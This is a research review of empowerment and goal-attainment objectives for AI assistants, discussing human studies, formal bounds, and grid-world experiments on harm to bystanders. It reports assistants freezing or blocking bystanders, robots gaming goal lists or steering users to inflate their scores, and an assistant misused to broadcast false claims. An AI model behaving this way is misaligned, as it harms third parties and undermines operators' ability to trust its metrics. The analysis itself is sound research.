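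A designer could instead choose sensors that leave out irrelevant details. If the robot counts only which room the person is in, the toggles contribute nothing and the robot unlocks the doors. Salge and Polani argue in *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* that an agent should be able to calculate empowerment from its own sensors. But for human empowerment, someone has to decide which differences matter to the person, and that requires much of the knowledge about goals that the method was meant to do without. The robot also stops protecting whatever the designer leaves out, which could include a toggle that controls the person's reading lamp. This approach doesn't solve the wheelchair problem either, because the kitchen and the garden are still different places after the swap.

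These choices also affect research on people. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, calculated the empowerment of people playing Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft. To get usable estimates, they left out movement and ignored details such as the exact positions of trees. They acknowledge that their results are sensitive to how they represented the game.

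The assistant could also switch to inferring the person's goal when the person seems ready to commit to one. Du and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, and their grid world shows how each could correct the other. When the goal-inference assistant got stuck with a block on the person's goal, switching to empowerment would have made it move the block, because the person was standing next to the block and could then have moved into its square.

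It is hard to tell when the assistant should switch from maximising empowerment to inferring the user's goal. A pilot who starts to descend may have decided to land or may have pressed the wrong button. The empowerment bonus helped most when the simulated pilot made such mistakes, so an assistant that treated every descent as a decision to land would lose much of that benefit. After switching, the assistant can make the usual errors of goal inference, and it may also treat other people worse. When Yang and colleagues gave an assistant the power to freeze a bystander, it disempowered the bystander in 96% of layouts when it used goal inference and in 27% when it maximised the user's empowerment.

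### Do people seek empowerment?

If people valued influence for its own sake, an assistant that gave them more of it would do some good even when the extra influence didn't help with their goals. The largest relevant study, *Empowerment contributes to exploration behaviour in a creative video game* (Brändle, Stocks and colleagues, 2023), analysed about 4.7 million moves by 29,493 players of Little Alchemy 2. Players start with water, fire, earth and air and combine elements to make up to 720 new ones. The game offers no other reward. The study defined an element's empowerment as the number of different elements it can help to make. "Human" leads to 83 others, while "alien" leads only to "UFO".

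Players favoured combinations that were likely to produce empowering elements. The researchers compared each chosen combination with a random one that the player could have tried. Because players didn't know the rules in advance, the researchers used neural networks to estimate what people might guess from the meanings of the words. In a statistical model of the choices, empowerment had a weight of 0.38, compared with 0.22 for a preference for elements the player had rarely used. Players were also more likely to continue if they had recently made empowering elements, while successful combinations by themselves slightly reduced the chance of continuing.

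The preference disappeared when the researchers scrambled the pictures and replaced the names with nonsense. The weight on empowerment was 0.30 among 97 people who played a smaller version of the game and −0.05 among 98 who played the scrambled version, which had the same rules. The second group had just as many possible combinations but could not tell which elements would open up more of them. An assistant that adds options to someone's environment may therefore do little for them if they can't foresee what the options lead to.

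The study supports the idea that people look for options, but it measures options by counting future elements, not by channel capacity. Players may also have wanted options as a means to an end, since the point of the game is to discover elements and an element that leads to 83 others helps them do that. The researchers tested whether players were only trying to make successful combinations by comparing successful choices with successful alternatives and failures with failures. Empowerment still predicted choices, but its weight was only 0.08. Brändle and colleagues also say that players may have set themselves goals, such as making a solar cell, and their analysis did not rule this out.

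Lidayan and colleagues used a measure closer to the original definition. They let 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 and over play Crafter for up to 20 minutes without giving them a goal. For each player, they used the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm to calculate the one-step capacity of every state from the results of the actions that player had tried, then added up the capacities. Players with higher totals unlocked more of the game's achievements, as did players who visited a greater variety of states, but players who gathered more new information did not.

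This correlation is weak evidence that players were seeking empowerment. The achievements cover all the meaningful changes a player can make, and a player's empowerment total rises as they find more situations where their actions have distinct effects. The two scores would therefore tend to rise together whatever motivated the player. In the same study, an artificial agent rewarded for achievements and staying healthy, but not for empowerment, reached a higher empowerment total than the children did.

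In both games, the researchers measured what people did, not how they felt about having less influence. In *Information-theoretic characterization of uncertainty in manual control* (2013), Trendafilov and Murray-Smith asked 12 people to play a phone game in which they steered a car along a moving road. Players could move left, move right or stay, and the researchers reduced their empowerment by adding noise and a delay.

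| Setting | Empowerment (bits) | Liked it most | Liked it least |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise or delay | 1.58 | 9 | 1 |
| Noise | 0.49 | 3 | 4 |
| Noise and delay | 0.06 | 0 | 7 |

On average, people spent more time off the road and felt more frustrated as empowerment fell. But four people liked the noise-only setting least, although it gave them more than seven times as much empowerment as the setting with noise and delay. The researchers note that the noise-only display was more erratic and stressful.

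The experiment can't separate a dislike of having little influence from a dislike of doing badly, because the noise and delay also made it harder to stay on the road. Salge and Polani cite the psychologist Martin Seligman, who argued in 1975 that people suffer mentally when their actions seem to have random effects or none. His argument is a reason to avoid leaving people with almost no influence, but it doesn't show that someone who already has plenty would benefit from more. To test that, an experiment would have to vary influence separately from success, for example by adding controls that have visible effects but don't help with the task.

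People may sometimes choose to have less power. In *I'm the leader and I'm going to save the world*, Vornhagen, Bennett and colleagues (2023) studied players' accounts of video games that had made them feel empowered or disempowered, in the everyday sense of those words. Disempowering experiences were often negative, but some players valued them for what they meant in the story.

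## Would measuring goal attainment work better?

Measuring goal-attainment capability avoids both failures described in the last section, but it depends on a list of possible goals and a model of how people pursue them. If either is poor, the assistant can again raise its score without helping the person.

Heitzig and Potham (2025) proposed this kind of objective for AI systems in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. They published a revised version in August 2026 as *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, which draws on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach to welfare. Their robot estimates how well a person would do at each goal they might have, without trying to infer which goal they actually have.

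### From one goal to a person's power

A goal is a set of states in which the world is as the person wants it, such as all the states in which they are in the kitchen. The person's capability for goal $g$ in state $s$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } g \text{ holds in } s, \\ 0 & \text{if it does not and } s \text{ is final}, \\ \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

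The average in the last line is over the next state $s'$, assuming that the person pursues $g$, other people behave as the model predicts and the robot follows its own policy. Suppose someone has two tries at a stiff door, each try works half the time, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. After one failure, their capability is $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. At the start it is $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.45) = 0.65$. Without discounting, it would be 0.75, the probability of getting through.

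Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals on the list:

$$W(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

The exponent $\zeta$ is greater than 1. If a person can choose between $k$ goals and reach any of them with certainty, their power is $\log_2 k$ bits, the same as under empowerment. In the hall with four rooms, individual power without discounting is 2 bits when the doors are unlocked. When they are locked, the sum is zero, so its logarithm is minus infinity.

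*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* derives this formula from conditions that any reasonable score should meet, in the researchers' view.

| Condition | What it forces |
|---|---|
| The names of the goals don't matter, any gain in capability raises the score, a goal that is equally attainable in two situations doesn't affect which ranks higher, and unreachable goals add nothing | A sum over goals of some function of capability |
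| Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one raises the score | The function curves upwards |
| Multiplying every capability by the same factor, as a delay would, never changes a ranking | The function is a power of capability, with an exponent above 1 |
| The scores of two unconnected situations add up | The logarithm |

The conditions for capability itself narrow the choice of formula less. Capability must depend only on the probabilities of what happens, be zero exactly when the goal is out of reach, and be computable one step at a time. Many formulas satisfy these conditions, and the researchers say they chose the discounted probability because it is the simplest.

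### The exponent

The second condition in the table is a value judgement that reliable access to a few goals is worth more than unreliable access to many. Heitzig and Potham illustrate this with someone who can choose between two coin tosses. Each toss leads to one of a different pair of goals, so the person can reach any one of the four goals with probability 0.5. With exponent 2, the sum is $4 \times 0.5^2 = 1$, and its logarithm is 0.

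| Situation | Power, exponent 1 (bits) | Power, exponent 2 (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice between two certain goals | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Choice between two coin tosses, four goals in all | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| One certain outcome, no choice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One of four outcomes at random, no choice | 0 | −2 | 0 |

(These figures leave out the state the person is already in. The 2026 version requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, which adds at least 1 to each sum and keeps the score from going below zero.)

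The researchers want reliability to count so that the robot has a reason to reduce uncertainty. They favour an exponent of exactly 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical, although symmetry is not evidence about what people value. With $k$ goals, complete control scores $\log_2 k$, a fixed outcome scores 0, and an outcome left entirely to chance scores $-\log_2 k$.

With exponent 2, someone who can choose between the two coin tosses scores no higher than someone with a single fixed outcome and no choice. Yet if the four goals are equally likely, the first person gets what they want half the time and the second only a quarter of the time. The worse position can even score higher. A 45% chance of reaching whichever of the four goals one wants scores −0.30 bits, while one guaranteed goal scores 0 bits. A robot that maximised the score would therefore guarantee one goal, even if that made the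 other three impossible. A lower exponent would weaken this effect, but it would also weaken the incentive to make outcomes reliable.

### Allowing for human mistakes

Capacity assumes that a person could use any option perfectly. Individual power instead depends on what the robot's model predicts the person would do, including their mistakes.

Heitzig and Potham apply this to the length of a menu. Each of $k$ options leads to a different goal, and the person is Boltzmann-rational, so they choose the option they want with probability $e^\beta / (e^\beta + k - 1)$. The best menu has about $(e^\beta - 1)/(\zeta - 1)$ options. The table compares three menu lengths for $\beta = 3$ and $\zeta = 2$.

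| Options | Chance of choosing the intended one | Individual power (bits) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.80 | 2.32 |
| 19 | 53% | 2.40 | 4.25 |
| 100 | 17% | 1.51 | 6.64 |

A robot that maximised capacity would keep adding options, while one that maximised individual power would stop at 19. Nineteen options is still a long menu for someone who picks the wrong item almost half the time. The limit also depends on the exponent. With exponent 1, power would keep rising slowly as the menu grew, no matter how often the person made mistakes.

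The same reasoning can favour asking for confirmation. Suppose a person's response is wrong 10% of the time, and each step of delay multiplies their capability by 0.99. If the robot obeys the first command, their capability is 0.89. If it asks them to confirm once and starts again when the two responses disagree, their capability rises to 0.96. A second confirmation lowers it slightly, because the extra delay and false alarms outweigh the errors it prevents. A robot that maximised capacity would have no such reason to ask, because capacity does not account for slips.

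Goal attainment also eases the commitment problem, in which an assistant keeps people from using their options. The person in the hall has 2 bits of power before entering a room and 0 afterwards, so the robot still gains by making them wait. But it can't gain by holding them there forever, because capability depends on the robot's policy. If that policy is never to open the doors, every capability is zero from the start.

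### What attainment guarantees

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connected individual power to empowerment through a third quantity, goal revelation. This is the mutual information from the wheelchair example, between a person's goal $G$ and the trajectory $\xi$, the sequence of states that follows. It measures how much an observer who doesn't know the goal could learn about it by watching what happens. They proved that

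$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A^H \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}(s).$$

From right to left, these are the person's empowerment, the directed information that their actions actually generate, goal revelation, and a lower bound $B$ that increases with individual power.

The right-hand inequality holds because the maximum is taken over a set that includes the person's actual behaviour, averaged over the goals they might have. Effective empowerment can't exceed capacity for the same reason.

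The middle inequality says that a trajectory can't reveal more about the goal than the person's actions put into it. In a one-way chain from goal to actions to trajectory, this would follow from the standard rule that processing a signal never adds information. Feedback breaks the chain, because people also react to what has happened. Suppose the weather is random, and a person's only action is to say afterwards whether it was what they had hoped for. Anyone who hears this and knows the weather learns something about the person's hopes, although the person had no influence on the weather. James Massey's result for channels with feedback avoids the difficulty by going one step at a time. Once the history and the latest action are known, the goal has no further effect on the next state. Adding up the steps gives

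$$I(A^H \to \xi \mid s) = I(G;\xi \mid s) + I(A^H \to \xi \mid G, s).$$

The last term measures the influence that the goal doesn't explain, such as the effect of exploring or acting at random. It is never negative, which proves the inequality.

The left-hand inequality uses an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal the trajectory satisfied. This works if the goals are equally likely and no trajectory satisfies two of them. The guess is then right at least as often as the person succeeds. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how much uncertainty can remain when guesses are wrong at a given rate. For $N$ goals, let $c = 2^{W(s)}/N$, which is the average capability if the exponent is 1. The floor is

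$$B(s) = \log_2 N - h(1-c) - (1-c)\log_2(N-1),$$

where $h(x)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $x$. If $c$ is no better than a random guess, the floor is zero. Higher exponents are allowed, but they make $c$ smaller and the guarantee weaker.

The table gives all four quantities, in bits, for the hall and the powered wheelchair, with exponent 1 and no discounting.

| Situation | Floor | Goal revelation | Realised influence | Empowerment |
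|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, doors unlocked | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.70 |
| Hall, toggle board on | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9.00 |
| Wheelchair, correct wiring | 0.53 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Wheelchair, swapped wiring | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Reliably reaching one's goals therefore requires some empowerment, but even a great deal of empowerment doesn't guarantee that a person can reach any of them. This is a good reason to measure attainment directly, but not to maximise goal revelation, which can be high even when the person always gets the wrong thing. Raising individual power raises the guaranteed minimum of goal revelation, but doesn't always raise goal revelation itself.

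Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also give two reasons why an observer may fail to learn the goal. Different goals may lead the person to behave in the same way, or different behaviour may have the same visible results. If a hundred goals produced only two ways of behaving, an observer could learn at most one bit about the goal from the trajectory, even if the person achieved everything they wanted.

### How often do the measures agree?

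The constructed examples show how much the measures can differ. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 1,000 random environments, which are less contrived. Each of the 50,000 states offered eight actions and five possible outcomes, and the simulated person always took the action most likely to produce their desired outcome.

States averaged 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation. The floor guaranteed 0.274 bits of that goal revelation. Most of the uncertainty about the goal came from noise in the outcomes. Two goals led to the same action in only a third of the states.

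Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and goal revelation and the floor agreed in 41.8%. Two random picks from an environment's 50 states would agree only 2% of the time, so the researchers' comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The disagreements were also mostly small. On average, the state with the highest goal revelation had more empowerment than about 98% of the states in its environment.

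In an ordinary environment, a robot that chose the state with the most empowerment would often choose a good one. But the simulation left out the two features that cause the worst failures. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there was nothing irrelevant to control, and no outcomes had been swapped. The rankings also agreed less in larger environments. The average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between empowerment and goal revelation fell from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

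### A floor from interaction logs

Individual power is hard to check in a deployed system, because it depends on how people would do at goals they don't currently have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived a second floor that needs only two figures from records of use, and that also works when one outcome can satisfy several goals. Suppose that an operator divides the records into sessions of equal length. Let $\bar P$ be the share of sessions in which people achieve the goal they were pursuing, and let $\bar K$ be the average number of goals on the list that a session satisfies, whether or not anyone was pursuing them. With $N$ equally likely goals, a goal picked at random would be satisfied with probability $q = \bar K/N$. Then

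$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \ge \bar P \log_2 \frac{\bar P}{q} + (1-\bar P)\log_2\frac{1-\bar P}{1-q}.$$

The right-hand side measures how far the success rate is from what chance would produce. The proof reduces each session to a yes-or-no fact, whether the person got what they wanted. Discarding the rest of the record cannot add information, so the result is a lower bound on the information in the full record.

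As an example, take a service with eight possible tasks whose sessions satisfy 1.2 of them on average, so that $q$ is 15%.

| Success rate | Floor (bits) |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.51 |
| 50% | 0.49 |
| 15% | 0 |
| 0% | 0.23 |

A fall from 1.51 to 0.49 would show the operator that users' goals were having less effect on what they got. The success rate needs to be compared with chance because it can be high even when users have no influence. If every session satisfied 80% of the goals whatever the user wanted, the success rate would be 80% but the floor would be zero.

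The last row shows that the floor shares a weakness with goal revelation, since a service that always avoids what people want scores above zero. An operator would also have to check that the success rate was above chance.

The researchers want operators to use this figure for monitoring and not as a reward, because it would become unreliable if a system were rewarded for raising it. The system could, for instance, steer people towards tasks it can do easily, or influence how they report what they wanted. The forum post *a few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* similarly suggests using formal measures of power to track whether people are losing it, but cautions that such measures may not be suitable for an AI agent to optimise. It also recommends interviews and other social research, because figures on how much people use AI don't show whether they have lost anything important.

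Even as a monitor, the floor can miss a loss of options. It depends on a record of what each user was trying to do, and people may stop trying to do things that the system makes difficult. Their failures then disappear from the logs, so the success rate can rise while their real options shrink. The listed goals would also no longer be equally likely, as the floor assumes, so the operator would also need to watch for goals that people had stopped pursuing.

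### Who writes the list of goals?

Goal attainment handles the toggle board correctly only if the list of goals leaves out the toggles. If every final arrangement of the hall counted as a separate goal, individual power would match the 2005 definition of empowerment. The board would score 6 bits and the unlocked doors 2.32 bits, so the robot would again lock the doors.

The way the list divides up goals has a similar effect. Suppose a person at home can always make tea, and a robot could unlock the front door so that they can go out. If the list has one goal for tea and one for going out, unlocking the door adds 1 bit. If the list has eight goals for tea, one for each cup in the cupboard, unlocking the door adds only 0.17 bits. The robot might then do something less important instead.

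Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the list from what language models have learned about human goals, so that the robot needs no data about a particular person. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* acknowledges that a separate list is open to error and manipulation, because some goals may come in many more variations than others. For worlds where every history leads to a different state, one remedy it suggests is to make each possible state a goal. The list's writer would then no longer choose the goals, but the toggle problem would return. The 2025 paper had rejected single-state goals as too specific and noted that they would behave badly when the robot's model of the world became more detailed.

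The risk is greater if the robot can edit the list. It could raise the score by splitting an easy goal into many variants, as with the cups. Deleting goals that people can't reach would gain it nothing, since those already add nothing to the score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that a robot maximising goal attainment can game the choice of goals. They leave the analysis of this failure and a proposed design fix to a companion paper that does not appear to have been published by early December 2026. They also don't claim that any of their three quantities is a safe objective by itself.

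A designer could fix the list of goals in advance, but it would miss goals that people acquire later. Another option in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* is to weight each goal by how likely the person is to have it, and to update the weights from what they do. Goals for eight kinds of tea would then together count as much as one ordinary goal. But the robot would again be inferring the person's goals, so it could give too little weight to the one that mattered.

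### A model of how people behave

The robot also has to predict how a person would pursue goals they may never have had, and errors in this prediction can lead it to reduce the person's power. In the menu example, if the robot takes $\beta$ to be 5 when it is really 3, it offers 147 options instead of 19 and expects the person to choose correctly half the time. They do so only 12% of the time. Their individual power is then 1.10 bits, compared with the 2.40 bits they would have with 19 options and the robot's estimate of 5.22.

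Heitzig and Potham call the general danger "wishful thinking". A robot could have an inaccurate model of people that makes the robot's choices look more empowering than they are. Observing people might not correct the model, because the robot mostly sees them pursuing the goals they have.

Some of the inaccuracy is deliberate. In the 2025 version, the modelled person expects the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. The researchers say they included this assumption to influence the robot's behaviour, not to be realistic. It gives the robot a reason to make commitments, such as labelling a button and always doing what the label says, because the modelled person can then plan around them. Real people may trust a robot that has promised nothing, or ignore a promise it has made. The incentive may still be useful, but the resulting score would be a poor estimate of what those people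 could achieve.

### One small experiment

The published evidence that a robot can learn from such an objective is a single grid-world experiment in the 2025 paper. A simulated person stood behind a locked door that only the robot could open. The robot didn't know where the person wanted to go, and every open cell counted as a possible goal. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

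This shows that the calculation can produce helpful behaviour in a small world, but not that goal attainment works better than empowerment. Unlocking the door also lets the person reach more cells, so capacity with a long enough horizon would reward the same actions. The companion study announced in the 2026 paper, on estimating the scores in larger worlds and testing the approach empirically, also does not appear to have come out by early December. A useful comparison would include things that the person could control but had no reason to want, and a simulated person whose mistakes differed from those in the robot's model.

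## What happens to other people the assistant affects?

An assistant that gives one person more influence can take influence away from others, even when the people aren't competing for anything. The methods described so far measure only one person's influence, but a robot that helps a nurse also shares the corridors with patients and other staff.

Yang and colleagues studied this problem in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, a revision of their November 2025 paper *When Empowerment Disempowers*. They use "user" for the person the assistant helps and "bystander" for anyone else nearby.

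### Measuring a bystander's loss

Let $\mathcal{E}_B(s)$ be the bystander's effective empowerment in state $s$. If the assistant follows policy $\pi_A$, the bystander's expected total is

$$J_B(\pi_A) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, \mathcal{E}_B(s_t)\Big].$$

The assistant disempowers the bystander if this total is lower than it would be under a reference policy:

$$D_B = J_B(\pi_{\text{ref}}) - J_B(\pi_A) > 0.$$

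Suppose a bystander in a hallway tries to move in each of four directions equally often. Two directions lead into walls, so the bystander goes left a quarter of the time, goes right a quarter of the time and otherwise stays put. Their one-step effective empowerment is 1.5 bits. If the assistant blocks one side with a box, their empowerment falls to 0.81 bits. The bystander therefore loses 0.69 bits per step compared with a clear hallway, or 6.9 bits over ten steps without discounting.

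Yang and colleagues prove a theorem about assistants that do this sort of thing repeatedly. A trade-off action raises the user's expected total empowerment and lowers the bystander's by at least $\delta_B$. Let $\eta$ be the discounted number of extra times that the assistant takes such actions, compared with the reference policy. Let $\epsilon$ be the most that all the other differences between the two policies could give back to the bystander. Then

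$$D_B \ge \eta\,\delta_B - \epsilon,$$

so the assistant disempowers the bystander whenever $\eta\,\delta_B > \epsilon$. With five extra trade-off actions that cost 0.4 bits each, and other effects that return at most 1.5 bits, the bystander loses at least 0.5 bits.

The conclusion that the bystander loses overall follows almost directly from the assumption that the harmful actions outweigh everything else. Each loss also includes effects on later steps, so adding the losses can count the same harm twice, and $\epsilon$ has to cover that too. The theorem shows that the effect on a bystander depends on the assistant's policy, so two assistants in the same room can affect a bystander differently. It doesn't predict how often an assistant will choose trade-off actions.

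### Disempower-Grid

The researchers built a set of simulated worlds called Disempower-Grid to see how often disempowerment happens. They generated 400 random layouts of walls and boxes on a 5-by-5 grid, 100 for each of four sets of assistant abilities. The user and the bystander are programs that each plan a short route to their own goal and earn a reward for arriving. Neither reward depends on the other's.

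The assistant learned over episodes of 50 steps. One version's reward was the user's estimated empowerment, and another's was for helping the user reach their goal. Yang and colleagues call the second objective goal inference. However, this assistant observed the user's goal directly, so wrong guesses about the goal don't explain its effects. Neither reward included the bystander's empowerment.

To estimate a person's empowerment over a three-step horizon, the program simulated each possible first action, moved everyone at random for two more steps, and measured how much information the person's final position carried about their first action. The baseline was an assistant that acted at random. The table gives the share of layouts in which the trained assistant disempowered the bystander.

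| Assistant's abilities | Empowerment maximisation | Goal inference |
|---|---|---|
| Has a body, pushes adjacent boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Has a body, pushes and pulls adjacent boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Has no body, moves any box | 31% | 58% |
| Has no body, moves any box, can freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the assistants without a body. Greater ability didn't always mean more harm, since under empowerment maximisation the rate of harm to the bystander fell from 56% to 31% when the assistant could move any box. Yang and colleagues suspect that an assistant with more ways to help the user is less likely to harm the bystander by accident. An assistant without a body also can't stand in anyone's way, which may matter too.

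The definition counts any shortfall, however small, so an assistant that affected the bystander only by chance could score near 50%. The rates of 43% to 61% are therefore weaker evidence of systematic harm than the 96% rate.

### Freezing the bystander

Yang and colleagues suggest that the goal-inference assistant treats the bystander's movements as noise that might interfere with the user's progress. Freezing the bystander removes that noise, and nothing in the reward discourages the assistant from doing so. In the layout they examined, the assistant repeatedly froze the bystander when the bystander tried to move near the user.

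They argue that the empowerment-maximising assistant has less reason to stop a bystander's movements because it expects them. The simulations used to estimate its reward already include a bystander who moves at random.

That may be a feature of this estimator and not of empowerment. If an assistant's simulations showed the bystander standing still after a freeze, the assistant could have a reason to freeze them, much as Salge and Polani's robot had a reason to avoid unpredictable people. The researchers did not test their explanation by changing how the simulated bystander behaved.

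The 27% is also hard to interpret because the reference is a random assistant. When that assistant has the power to freeze people, it sometimes does, which already lowers the bystander's empowerment. The rate might be higher if the reference were an assistant that never used this power.

### Blocking and omission

The researchers also examined the layouts with the most disempowerment in each condition. These cases show how the harm can arise but not how often each kind occurs.

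In one layout, the assistant could push boxes but not pull them. It pushed some towards the bystander's goal, couldn't bring them back, and stood on the goal for the rest of the episode while the bystander kept trying to reach it. This happened under empowerment maximisation but not under goal inference, which gave the assistant a reason to go somewhere more useful. In another layout, an assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them to form a narrow gap and stood in it until the user headed that way. Results varied widely between training runs, and the assistant didn't always learn to do this.

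The 2025 version found blocking under other measures too. It trained assistants in four hand-designed grids, with estimated empowerment, the variance proxy, discrete choice or entropic choice as the objective. In a grid with a hallway, all four kinds of assistant blocked the bystander's way with a box.

An assistant can also disempower someone by not intervening. In one layout, a box trapped the bystander in a corner from the start. The assistant learned not to move the box because the user's goal never appeared in that corner. The bystander lost more when the assistant inferred the user's goal than when it maximised the user's empowerment, which gave it some reason to open up the corner.

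This counts as disempowerment only because the random assistant would sometimes free the bystander by accident. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander loses nothing. Someone who thinks an assistant should avoid harming bystanders but has no duty to help them would use that comparison instead and get a lower rate of disempowerment.

### From small grids to real bystanders

The experiments are good evidence that an assistant can harm a bystander without being rewarded for it. But they are a poor guide to how often this would happen in a home or hospital, partly because the program that generated the layouts started the user in a spot with few exits, placed boxes beside the user and kept the remaining boxes off the bystander's route. As a result, the user usually needed help and the bystander usually didn't, so the assistant had more room to worsen the bystander's position than to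 improve it.

The results also depend on the simulated people being scripted. The bystander can't ask the robot to move, complain to the user or learn to take another route, and Yang and colleagues suggest testing bystanders who adapt. The measure also assumes that people act at random, whereas the bystander heads for a goal. Effective empowerment calculated from such predictable behaviour would be zero. The reported rates reflect how much room the bystander had to manoeuvre over the next three steps.

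Assistants already in use affect other people in ways that an estimate based on where people can walk on a grid doesn't measure. *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026), a review of research on language-model assistants, describes people who shared an account and left out sensitive details or deleted their histories because others could read them. It also describes an impersonator who got an assistant to broadcast false claims about someone else.

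### Adding the bystander to the objective

An obvious remedy is joint empowerment, in which the assistant maximises the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. Yang and colleagues tried this in 110 further layouts, where each person had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Joint empowerment raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest. Across all 106, it significantly raised the bystander's reward but significantly lowered the user's.

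An earlier conference abstract, *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance* (2025), reported that extensions of this kind let an assistant empower one person without harming another. The researchers now describe the trade-off as fundamental. However, they tested only equal weights for the user and the bystander, and giving the user more weight might have protected the bystander with less loss to the user. They acknowledge that there is no correct answer about whom to prioritise. The assistant would also need to know which actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic in a busy place.

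The conflict is easier to avoid when the robot has no particular user. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes a robot trained to move among people and rewarded for their empowerment, so that it would disturb them as little as possible.

A designer could also require the assistant to avoid harm without requiring it to help. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) describes a reward that falls when an agent leaves others with worse prospects than they had at the start, but doesn't rise when it leaves them with better ones. Applied to empowerment, this reward would penalise an assistant for reducing a bystander from 1.5 bits to 0.81, but give it nothing for raising them to 2. The assistant would therefore have no reason to free a bystander who was already trapped.

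Under a simple sum, the user's gain can outweigh the bystander's loss. Suppose an assistant can leave both people with 2 bits each, or block the bystander so that the user has 4 bits and the bystander has 0.5. Blocking raises the total from 4 bits to 4.5, so the assistant would block the bystander.

### Combining many people's power

*A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* combines people's power with a formula that limits such exchanges. If $W_h(s)$ is the individual power of person $h$, calculated from the goals they could attain, then the group's power is

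$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi W_h(s)}.$$

The number $\xi > 0$ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. If $\xi = 1$ and everyone can attain each of their available goals with certainty, each person contributes one divided by their number of available goals. People with few available goals therefore dominate the sum. The table shows some results for two people with $\xi = 1$.

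| First person (bits) | Second person (bits) | Simple sum | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0.38 |
| 10 | 1 | 11 | 0.997 |

For powers of 3 and 1, the calculation is $-\log_2(1/8 + 1/2) = 0.68$. An equal split of 2 and 2 gives $-\log_2(1/4 + 1/4) = 1$, so a robot that maximised $P$ would prefer it. With this exponent, the group's score can never exceed the power of its least powerful member.

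The rule still allows the robot to trade one person's options for another's. According to Heitzig and Potham, if someone with many options loses one, the robot can make up for it by giving two more to another person with the same number, or five more to someone with twice as many. The robot will also usually divide resources equally, but not if sharing makes them useless. Suppose a piece of equipment gives its owner 3 bits, but half of it gives nothing. Splitting it leaves both people with 0 bits and $P = -1$, whereas giving it all to one person gives $P = -0.17$.

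Heitzig and Potham chose $\xi = 1$ in 2025 because it protects a person's last binary choice. If two people have 1 bit each and one of them loses it, no gain to the other can restore the score. But this is guaranteed only when there is one beneficiary. With three people at 1 bit each, the robot would take the last bit from one of them if this raised the other two above 2 bits. In general, the protection holds if the number of beneficiaries who start with 1 bit each is at most $2^\xi - 1$. For a million such beneficiaries, $\xi$ would have to be about 20.

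The guarantee also fails for people who have less than 1 bit of power. *Protected Income and Inequality Aversion* (2024) examines formulas of the same form for income. These formulas cap how much one person can lose for another's benefit, so they don't protect someone whose income is below the cap. Here the cap is 1 bit when $\xi = 1$ and both people start with equal power. When both have half a bit, the robot would take all of one person's power if doing so raised the other's above 1.27 bits.

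Heitzig and Potham's published experiment included only one person, so it didn't test how a robot would behave under this rule.

### Value judgements in the formula

Heitzig and Potham derive the formula from axioms, several of which are judgements about fairness. One is anonymity, which means that only how power is distributed matters, not who has it. Someone who buys a care robot for a disabled parent might reject this, because the parent would get no priority over a visitor. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* suggests a compromise in which the robot serves its own user but avoids actions that would reduce people's long-term power below its present level.

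The Pigou–Dalton principle favours transfers from people with more to people with less. *The Pigou-Dalton Principle and the Structure of Distributive Justice* (Adler, 2013) describes the standard version, in which the recipient gains exactly what the donor loses and does not end up with more than the donor. Applying the principle to bits requires a further judgement, because an equal transfer of bits can reduce the total number of attainable goals. Moving one bit from a person with 3 bits to a person with 1 reduces the donor's attainable goals from eight to four and raises the recipient's from two to four, so the total falls from ten to eight. A utilitarian maximising the total number of attainable goals would object to this transfer, and would also reject the axiom that no gain to one person can make up for certain losses to another.

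Egalitarians who think inequality is bad in itself may object for a different reason. The formula's score rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses, so it ranks 3 bits for one person and 2 for another above 2 bits each.

The independence axiom requires the robot to ignore anyone whose power is the same under both options. In *Relative Priority*, the philosopher Buchak argues that a person's good should count for more when they are worse off than others. On that view, whether to help Anna or Ben could depend on how they compare with Clara, even if neither choice affects her.

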